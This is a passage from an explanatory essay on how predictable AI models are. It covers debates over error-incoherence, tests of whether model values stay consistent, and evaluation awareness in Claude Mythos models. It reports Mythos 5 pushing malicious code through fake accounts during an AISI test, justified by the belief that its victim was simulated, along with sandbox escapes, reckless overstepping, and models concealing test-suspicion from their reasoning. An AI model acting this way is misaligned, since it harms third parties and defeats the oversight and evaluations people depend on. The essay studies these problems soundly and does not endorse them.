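The word "incoherence" drew the most criticism. People who worry about an AI coherently pursuing a bad goal mean that its actions work together toward that goal, whereas the study measured whether mistakes repeat when someone asks the same question again. One critic pointed out that a very accurate model with tiny bias and slightly larger but still tiny variance would count as extremely incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Another noted that a perfect player has to act randomly in some games, so varied behavior can be a sign of skill.

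Critics also doubted that the results are very relevant to a model that hides its aims. Such a model would behave well during testing, and its few mistakes might be quite random. In that case, researchers could learn nothing from its error-incoherence about what it planned to do later.

The AISI incident shows how the two meanings differ. If we treat Mythos 5's 43 runs as attempts at one pass/fail question and count the 9 with unsanctioned actions as failures, the error-incoherence is 34/43, or about 0.79, so most of the error came from variation between runs. Yet in the worst run, the malicious code and the fake accounts were parts of a single plan. An agent can be inconsistent between runs and still pursue a harmful goal effectively within one.

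The researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and revised their blog post to refer to incoherence in errors. The revised post also describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which is a fairer summary of the results than the paper's statement that larger models are "often more incoherent". But they defended the main idea. They argued that consistent scheming toward the wrong outcome would show up as bias, and that a model whose variance was much larger than its bias would be less likely to pursue the same bad goal every time. They made an exception for goals that developers had rewarded by mistake, which they think researchers should worry about relatively more. The shop's flattering model would belong in this group.

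A different objection is that difficulty could explain the result about longer reasoning, since models reason longer about harder questions and may also answer them less consistently. Hägele and colleagues anticipated this and compared answers to the same question, grouping them by whether they used more or less reasoning than usual. The answers with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

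A critic replied that this doesn't fully solve the problem. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model wrote them. The study can't rule this out, so it doesn't show that reasoning for longer causes inconsistency.

The correlation is useful for forecasting either way. If the shop's model writes three pages of reasoning about a kind of complaint it usually settles in two lines, the developer has reason to think another attempt might produce a different outcome. She could send such complaints to a human.

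This doesn't mean she should make the model reason less. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Similarly, clerks usually do better work when they have more time for each form, but a clerk who spends unusually long on one form is probably confused by it.

### Whether values become more coherent with size

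Under Vingean uncertainty, an observer can foresee the result of an agent's actions but not the actions themselves. This requires the agent's aim to stay the same across situations. To test that, researchers have to check whether a model's choices in different situations are consistent with the same aim, since repeating a single question isn't enough.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models have preferences that fit together, and that they fit together better in larger models. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510. A utility function could represent the choices, which were mostly transitive: a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. If this were true of models' values in general, larger models would be easier to predict from their aims.

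Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. They took some of the same statements and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder that might run, for example, from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They kept 100 ladders after people and another AI model checked them.

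They then made models choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. Someone who prefers easing the disease to building a new park should also prefer curing it to building the park. So a model should choose each rung over a given statement at least as often as it chose the previous rung. A single drop anywhere on the seven rungs counts as a failure.

On average, the models passed this test for only 59.5 percent of the combinations of ladder and statement. The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 do not show a steady improvement with size:

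| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the ladders. When a model compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one about 97 percent of the time. But it could pick a lower rung over the park and then the park over a higher rung.

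Reasoning helped all three versions of GPT-5.4, and the smallest with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But GLM-4.5, an openly available model, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues warn that companies often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The test fails a ladder if its share of wins drops even slightly between rungs, such as from 50 to 48 percent, even if it otherwise rises with every rung. But a ladder passes if it always wins or always loses on all seven rungs, although the model's choices then don't reflect the difference between the rungs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 percent with reasoning, but its average share of wins was notably flat from the bottom of the ladder to the top, so some of its apparent coherence may be insensitivity to that difference.

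Imperfectly ordered values can still be fairly predictable. Ajayi and colleagues used four fifths of each model's comparisons to predict its choices in the rest, based on the rung and the statement competing with that rung. The average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.66 when they shuffled the rungs. A developer could therefore predict many individual choices but couldn't rely on a principle such as "it always prefers the better treatment".

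She would also have to know the ladder's subject. Among the models that reasoned, the average pass rate was 89 percent for ladders about life and species but only 39 percent for ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text.

The two studies used different tests and models, so the newer one doesn't prove that Mazeika and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested. It does show that a model can look coherent on a fixed list of choices and much less coherent when the details change. This makes it harder to predict a capable model's conduct in new situations from its stated values.

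### Test awareness and Claude Mythos 5.2

A developer also needs to know whether a model will behave the same way with customers as it did in her tests. OpenAI's simulated conversations predicted real rates of misbehavior fairly well. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 gave less warning. Before the model's release in June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like its earlier model Opus 4.8 and was better aligned than other companies' models. Anthropic did report that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and seemed to know that it was overstepping. A month later, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test.

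Anthropic later tested for the behavior seen in such incidents, including biased reasoning and a willingness to probe boundaries, and Mythos 5 did unusually badly. The tests could measure the tendency, but Anthropic ran them when it already knew what to look for. It could not find a single cause in the training, but found that biased reasoning had declined in its models over time.

Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to escape from sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). A sandbox is an isolated space meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an independent review of the company's safety report, tentatively agreed.

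The same report gives a reason to be cautious about these results. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests on a model. The model suspects a test in 96 of them and misbehaves in 3 of the 100. If all 3 were among the 4 runs without suspicion, the model misbehaved in 75 percent of the runs where it suspected nothing. If none were, its true rate of misbehavior in such runs could still be about 50 percent, because 4 runs are too few to rule that out. The auditor can therefore learn very little from a low overall rate about how the model acts when it thinks the situation is real.

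A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic's constitution asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them, and the company also looked for signs that suspicion affected their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

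The score doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on behavior.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one attempt to measure the effect directly, in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehavior became more common when they removed the parts that recognized a test, and less common when they inserted such parts into reasoning that had lacked them. In that case, tests would make the model look better than it was. But Mythos 5 used the belief that its victim was simulated as an excuse to attack. Tests could make a model look worse than it is if it misbehaves because it thinks nobody real will be hurt.

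Researchers disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better when AISI replayed the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two main explanations as better training and greater awareness of being evaluated. Some evidence supports each. Biased reasoning declined, and Anthropic suspects that changes to its training were responsible, which fits the first explanation. But the audits also found that suspicion of being evaluated shaped more choices in Mythos 5.2 than in earlier models, which fits the second.

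The problem had already limited what outsiders could learn about earlier models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested before release. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

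Models also don't always say when they suspect a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* links the general increase in test awareness to reinforcement learning, because Anthropic saw it rise steadily during that stage of Opus 4.5's training. It also suggests that some models may have learned to keep such thoughts out of their written reasoning because Anthropic had accidentally trained on that reasoning. An auditor who counts only the runs in which a model mentions a test could therefore underestimate how often it suspects one. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the company's best at controlling what it writes while thinking, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider trend. The institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make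 AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, would help. It would also help to change a model's beliefs about whether it is being tested and publish how much its behavior changes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.
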